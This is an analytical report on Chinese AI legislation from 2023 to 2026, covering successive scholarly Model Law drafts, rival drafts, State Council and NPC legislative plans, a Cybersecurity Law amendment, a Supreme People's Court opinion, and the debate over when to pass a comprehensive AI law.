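### Ways to avoid punishment

The draft also gave companies ways to avoid these penalties. Article 55 would require the regulator to list minor violations that it would handle through guidance and criticism instead of punishment. Article 56 would require it to set up a regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which companies try out products under supervision with reduced duties and liability. The regulator would decide who could take part and how large the reductions would be.

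Article 69 is much more generous. If a company breaks the law but an evaluation finds its compliance programme effective, the regulator must treat the violation as minor and exempt it from punishment. For criminal offences, prosecutors may decline to arrest or charge, or may recommend a lighter sentence.

The administrative exemption covers violations of any seriousness. The lab with revenue of RMB 5 billion could face a fine of RMB 200 million and pay nothing if it built a good compliance programme. The article also does not specify who evaluates the programme or require that it existed before the violation. The idea behind the exemption is reasonable, because a regulator should care more about preventing the next leak than about collecting money. But a company that expects an exemption has less reason to spend money on compliance before it gets caught. Limiting the exemption to first offences,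 or to cases without serious harm, would have kept most of the benefit.

### Open-source models

Chen's main objection was that the Model Law has no separate rules for open-source models, which their makers publish for others to download and modify. Some of these makers are researchers who can't afford ongoing compliance work. Chen also argued that open models spread knowledge and put competitive pressure on dominant companies, which typically keep their best models to themselves. The only mention of open source in version 1.0 is a promise in Article 16 to encourage open-source platforms and communities.

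The objection is strong, because anyone who offers AI to the public is a provider, even if they offer it for free. A doctoral student who posts a model online would have to file it, audit it every two years and give 30 working days' notice before taking it down. Some duties would be nearly impossible to meet. The student can't log what the model does on other people's computers and may not know whom to warn about a defect. The developer of an open foundation model can't cut off a violator who already has a copy.

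One argument against exempting all open models is that the duties that don't work for them, such as withdrawing a faulty product, are the ones that limit the damage when something goes wrong. A full exemption would therefore remove protection where recall is hardest, and would also benefit large companies that can easily afford to comply. Exempting only small, non-commercial projects would have met Chen's concern about researchers while removing much less protection. Later versions added incentives for open source.

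### Overlap with data protection law

In DigiChina's forum, Hunter Dorwart, a lawyer at Bird & Bird, suggested that companies could meet some of the duties through work they already did to comply with privacy law. For example, a company could put the disclosures about its AI in its privacy policy and use one impact assessment for several purposes.

The division of roles would be harder to reconcile. Under the privacy law, whoever decides why and how to use personal information has the main responsibility, and a contractor that processes it on their behalf has fewer duties. The Model Law assigns duties according to who built the AI and who offers it. If a hospital hired a start-up to sort patients' records with AI, the hospital would bear the main responsibility under the privacy law, but under the Model Law it would only be a user and the start-up would be the provider. Dorwart expected such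 mismatches to raise new questions about how companies divide liability in their contracts, and overlapping filings and security assessments to complicate compliance further.

Dorwart also noted that the privacy law already has provisions on automated decisions that harm individuals, but knew of no case in which the authorities had enforced them. Those provisions would cover the loan applicant whom Article 36 leaves out, so enforcing them would help that applicant more than passing the new law would.

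## What became of the proposals, September 2023 to December 2026

After August 2023, Zhou Hui's team kept revising its unofficial draft law, and other scholars wrote competing drafts. The government did not publish a draft of its own, and in 2025 the State Council dropped the AI law from its annual legislative plan.

### Later versions of the Model Law

Version 1.1 of the model law came out on 7 September 2023, three weeks after the first version. *Artificial Intelligence Model Law 1.1* (2023), a short notice from the American law firm Akin, describes it as an update covering safety and who is responsible for what. More revisions were due to follow.

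Version 2.0 appeared on 16 April 2024, and many more people worked on it than on version 1.0. According to MLex's *Chinese experts suggest negative list system be included in proposed AI law* (2024), the drafters came from 20 leading academies and universities, and some of them were advising the government on AI legislation. The drafters therefore had closer ties to the government than those of version 1.0, but the text was still a proposal by scholars.

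The drafters kept the negative list. Akin's *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law* (2024) notes that they distinguished more clearly between permits for listed AI and registration for everything else, so that the compliance burden would not unsettle companies. The new user threshold for filing served the same purpose. They also added rules on open source, according to the abstract of *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.2.0* (2024).

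Version 3.0 followed in June 2025, with thirty named drafters. Zhou and colleagues again kept the negative list and the split between developers and providers. Most of the changes they describe would help companies. Small firms would get tax incentives and access to third-party evaluation, and open-source projects would get separate incentives. The safe harbour for generative AI is meant for cases where it is unclear what or who caused the harm. MLex's *China's AI law academic proposal highlights fair-use, safe harbor rules*, which appears to describe this version, also mentions fair-use rules for training open-source foundation models.

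These changes only partly answer Qiheng Chen's objection that version 1.0 had no separate rules for open-source models. Rewarding a doctoral student for publishing a model doesn't by itself remove the duty to file or audit it.

Version 3.0 also protects whistleblowers. This could matter a lot for developers, since version 1.0 relied on safety tests and records that few people outside the company would see. An employee could report that a lab had skipped a test. Another new provision requires an assessment of whether new and existing rules still suit the technology, which might identify some of the overlaps that lawyers complained about.

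### A draft without a permit system

Seven specialists wrote the rival draft of March 2024, which is also unofficial. *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) requires a permit only where another law or a State Council regulation already requires one, and instead puts extra duties on "critical AI". Article 50 defines this as AI used in critical infrastructure, AI that significantly affects people's life, freedom or dignity, and foundation models above a certain size or scale of use. Other laws and regulations can add to the list.

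The Wuhan company that wants to build software for electricity grids would need a permit before it could train anything under the Model Law, whereas it could start at once under the March draft. If the authorities later notified it that its system was critical AI, it would have to register within seven working days, name a person responsible for safety, prepare an emergency plan and assess the risks at least once a year, though it could do the assessment itself.

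The March draft is better than version 1.0 in at least two places. Article 61 grades AI by the harm it may cause, whether or not anyone attacks or misuses it, so it clearly covers a system that fails by itself. Article 35 would cover the loan applicant whom the Model Law leaves out, because it gives anyone whose rights an AI product may significantly affect a right to an explanation and lets them reject a decision made by AI alone.

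The draft does not say how large a foundation model must be to count as critical, much as the Model Law leaves its negative list blank. It also creates no new regulator. Existing departments would supervise AI in their own fields under a national coordination mechanism, which would leave the "nine dragons" in place.

Article 24 lets developers train models on copyrighted works without permission or payment if the use differs from the work's original purpose and does not unreasonably harm the owner. The developer must mark the source conspicuously, which is close to impossible for a model trained on billions of web pages. Article 36 allows copyright in AI-generated content, depending on how much the user contributed. The rights go to the user unless the user and the provider agree otherwise.

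The draft's liability rules cover users as well as developers and providers, whereas the Model Law's compensation rule covers only developers and providers. The draft also encourages companies to buy insurance. Under Article 44, an insurer could inspect a company's safety measures if the contract allowed it, and could raise the premium or cancel the policy if the company neglected them. Insurers have money at stake, so they might check more carefully than a company auditing itself.

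### The Zhejiang draft

In October 2026, four law and legislation institutes, most of them at Zhejiang University, published another unofficial draft. Caixin's *Zhejiang University's Proposed AI Law Is Released* (2026) lists some of the questions the draft is meant to settle, such as whether a company may train a model on an illustrator's work without permission, and how the victim of a face-swapped video can collect evidence.

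Scholars told Caixin that the draft also responds to complaints from companies about duplicated compliance work, too many procedures before launch, and heavy burdens on small and medium-sized firms. China had no AI law in 2026, so these complaints must have been about its existing rules. A comprehensive law could reduce the burden on business if it merged overlapping filings and assessments. Version 1.0 would have increased it by adding another filing.

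### The AI law leaves the State Council's list

The AI law stayed in the State Council's plans for one more year. The 2024 plan, issued on 9 May, had 21 bills in its upper tier, according to China IP Law Update's *China's State Council Releases 2024 Legislative Work Plan* (2024). Geopolitechs (2024), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, reported that the draft AI law was again only in the preparatory tier. Akin wrote that the State Council would submit the draft in 2024, repeating the press's mistake from the year before.

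The Standing Committee's 2024 plan, released a day earlier, did not include an AI law. NPC Observer found only an instruction to research legislative projects on several subjects, including "the healthy development of artificial intelligence".

In 2025 the State Council adopted similar wording. The annex to its *Notice on Issuing the 2025 Legislative Work Plan* (2025) lists 16 bills in the upper tier and 25 in the preparatory tier, and the AI law is in neither. In the main text, the State Council promises to advance legislative work on the healthy development of AI, in a single sentence at the end of a paragraph on science, education and culture. The government marks the published text as abridged, so the law may be listed in an unpublished part. But if the draft were still listed, the State Council would have had little need for a separate sentence.

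Like the paragraph on AI in the Standing Committee's five-year plan, this wording does not commit anyone to a single statute.

The State Council gave no reason for it in the plan. The closest thing to an official explanation is a July 2024 speech by Wang Hongyu, who headed the research office of the Standing Committee's Legislative Affairs Commission. According to Geopolitechs, Wang warned against exaggerating the risks of early AI and said China could lose its competitive position by pursuing safety too hard. Wang cited Britain's Red Flag Act of 1865, which required a person to walk ahead of self-propelled road vehicles, as an example of how law can hold back an industry.

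Wang wanted to proceed in phases. Courts and lawmakers would first extend existing law by interpretation, for instance on the use of copyrighted works in training. Local governments or the State Council would make rules for particular uses, as they had for connected cars. Short laws or amendments would deal with the most urgent problems. A general AI law would cover only fundamental questions common to the whole field.

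Geopolitechs inferred from this speech that China would not pass an AI law for at least two or three years. Almost two and a half years later, the prediction has held up. The same thinking plausibly led to the draft's removal from the 2025 list, though slow drafting would also explain it. According to Changhao Wei's newsletter *January 2024* (2024), the NPC's education and science committee had promised to press State Council departments to speed up their drafting, so that an AI law could enter a yearly plan "when the conditions are ripe". Two years later, Wei's *Updates on NPC Delegates' 2025 Legislative Proposals* (2026) found no meaningful news of the law in the committees' latest reports.

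### Changes to existing law

The legislature added AI to a national law in 2025 by amending the Cybersecurity Law. *China plans to revise Cybersecurity Law to address challenges imposed by AI* (Cao, 2025) quotes Wang Xiang, a spokesman for the Legislative Affairs Commission, on the draft, which provided for state support for basic research, algorithms and AI infrastructure, better ethical guidelines, and stronger monitoring, assessment and regulation of safety risks. The Standing Committee passed the amendment at the end of October, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

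The amendment gives regulators a statutory basis for treating AI risks as their responsibility, but Wang Xiang's description of it includes no obligations for companies and no permit, filing or fine specific to AI. The amendment covers a very small part of what the Model Law proposed.

The courts went further on 7 September 2026, when the Supreme People's Court issued an opinion on how judges should handle disputes involving AI. In CCTV News' *A Yardstick for Judging AI Disputes* (2026), Shen Weixing of Tsinghua University explains that companies are liable only if they were at fault. Makers of open-source AI can avoid liability because they give their work away and can't control what others do with it. If a car with driver assistance crashes, the driver, manufacturer and seller share the damages according to their responsibility, or equally if the court can't separate their shares.

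Version 1.0 of the Model Law would have favored claimants more, because it presumed fault. But the court now has a rule for dividing liability among several responsible parties, at least for cars, which version 1.0 lacked. The opinion also closely fits Wang Hongyu's first phase, because the court used existing law to settle questions that an AI law might have answered.

### "Comprehensive legislation" in 2026

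Officials talked about an AI law more often in 2026. In March the justice minister, He Rong, said that the government would speed up its study of legislation on AI and other fields that year, Caixin reported. In its work report the same month, the Standing Committee promised more research on AI legislation. Xu Anbiao, a member of the committee, told the Chinese-language Global Times (2026) that lawmakers everywhere were struggling to balance regulating AI with protecting its development.

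Both yearly plans came out on 11 May. In the preface to its plan, the State Council promised to accelerate "comprehensive legislation for the healthy development of artificial intelligence", as translated in China IP Law Update's *China State Council's 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026). It also promised better rules on shared elements such as data, computing power and algorithms, and on important uses of AI. The 2025 plan's sentence on AI legislation contained neither "accelerate" nor "comprehensive".

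But the annex still has no AI law or regulation among its 14 upper-tier drafts, 28 preparatory-tier drafts and 24 administrative regulations to make or revise. The Radio and Television Law and the Pharmacists Law, which appeared on either side of the AI law in the 2023 list, are both in the preparatory tier.

The National People's Congress Standing Committee's plan is no more specific. It lists 15 bills for further review and 19 for a first review, none of them on AI. A third group, made up of preparatory projects, ends with several unnamed ones on subjects such as taxation, online violence and the healthy development of AI. The relevant bodies are to do the research and drafting, and the committee will schedule reviews as circumstances allow.

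On 27 May the vice minister of justice, Wu Zeng, repeated that the government would move faster to study and advance comprehensive AI legislation, according to a China Central Television report carried by Huanqiu (2026). He also mentioned legislation on the low-altitude economy, meaning drones and other low-flying aircraft. Regulators had indicated only months earlier that a comprehensive law on the low-altitude economy would be premature, so mentioning the two together does not suggest that an AI bill was close.

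The most recent statement, on 3 November, went a little further. Wang Ruomeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission (the state planning agency), promised faster work on "foundational" and comprehensive legislation that would form the main framework of China's AI law. According to Caixin, Wang also promised separate legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses, as well as safety standards covering AI's whole life cycle. That sounds like a general statute with narrower rules around it, though Wang did not name a bill or give a date.

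The present legislature's term ends in March 2028. At the usual pace, an AI bill would need to reach the Standing Committee by about May 2027 to pass before then.

### One law now or separate rules first

Chinese scholars have argued throughout about when to pass a comprehensive AI law. Zhi Zhenfeng, who works at the law institute of the academy that produced the Model Law, argued for waiting in Legal Daily's *China Proposes to Speed Up Legislation on the Healthy Development of AI* (2026). Zhi said that short, targeted rules had already dealt effectively with problems such as the misuse of face recognition. Zhi also argued that industries use AI so differently that a law covering them all could end up as a set of empty principles, and that court cases, local laws and pilot schemes would give national lawmakers experience to draw on.

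The Model Law's blank negative list supports Zhi's second point to some extent.

Zhi would have lawmakers pass a comprehensive law once they understood how AI develops, how industries use it, and how well existing rules and supervision work. These conditions are sensible, but it is hard to judge whether they have been met, because AI changes so quickly that someone could always argue that lawmakers don't yet understand it well enough.

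Fang Lan and the other deputies who asked for an AI law in 2023 wanted one soon. Wei reports that one of their aims was to protect human rights. In *Artificial Intelligence Legislation: EU Experience and China's Path*, Xu Wei and Zhang Limei (2024) also say China urgently needs a proper system of AI legislation. They find that its current rules have unclear aims, an incomplete structure, no clear regulator, rigid methods and gaps in jurisdiction. They recommend combining a general law with specific rules, including a clear minimum standard of safety so that vaguer security worries don't hold back the industry.

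This side also has practical arguments. In *How Should Legislation Tackle the Problems of AI Governance?*, an article from the prosecutors' newspaper, Zhong (2026) points out that AI's risks cross sectors while each ministry makes rules for its own. The lawyer Zeng Lin gave Zhong the example of the Interim Measures on generative AI, which forbid providers from infringing intellectual property when they train models but are only departmental rules. A court can use them to judge how careful a company should have been, but not as the direct legal basis for finding that it infringed copyright.

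That problem is real, but an amendment to the Copyright Law would solve it without a comprehensive law. Zhi also wants to raise the legal rank of the rules on algorithm filing and safety assessment in the next three to five years. The two camps disagree mainly about whether the general statute should come first or last, and less about what China's AI rules should eventually contain.

Several experts interviewed by Zhong brought up the Collingridge dilemma. A new technology is easiest to control early on, when nobody knows what harm it will do, but by the time the harm is clear, the technology is everywhere and hard to control. This can be an argument for passing a comprehensive law early or for trying separate rules first, depending on the harm. If a badly designed rule on chatbot labels can be fixed next year, trying separate rules first carries little risk. Waiting for experience makes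 much less sense for a system that could cause irreversible damage the first time it goes wrong, and the Model Law's permit system would have been most useful in those cases.
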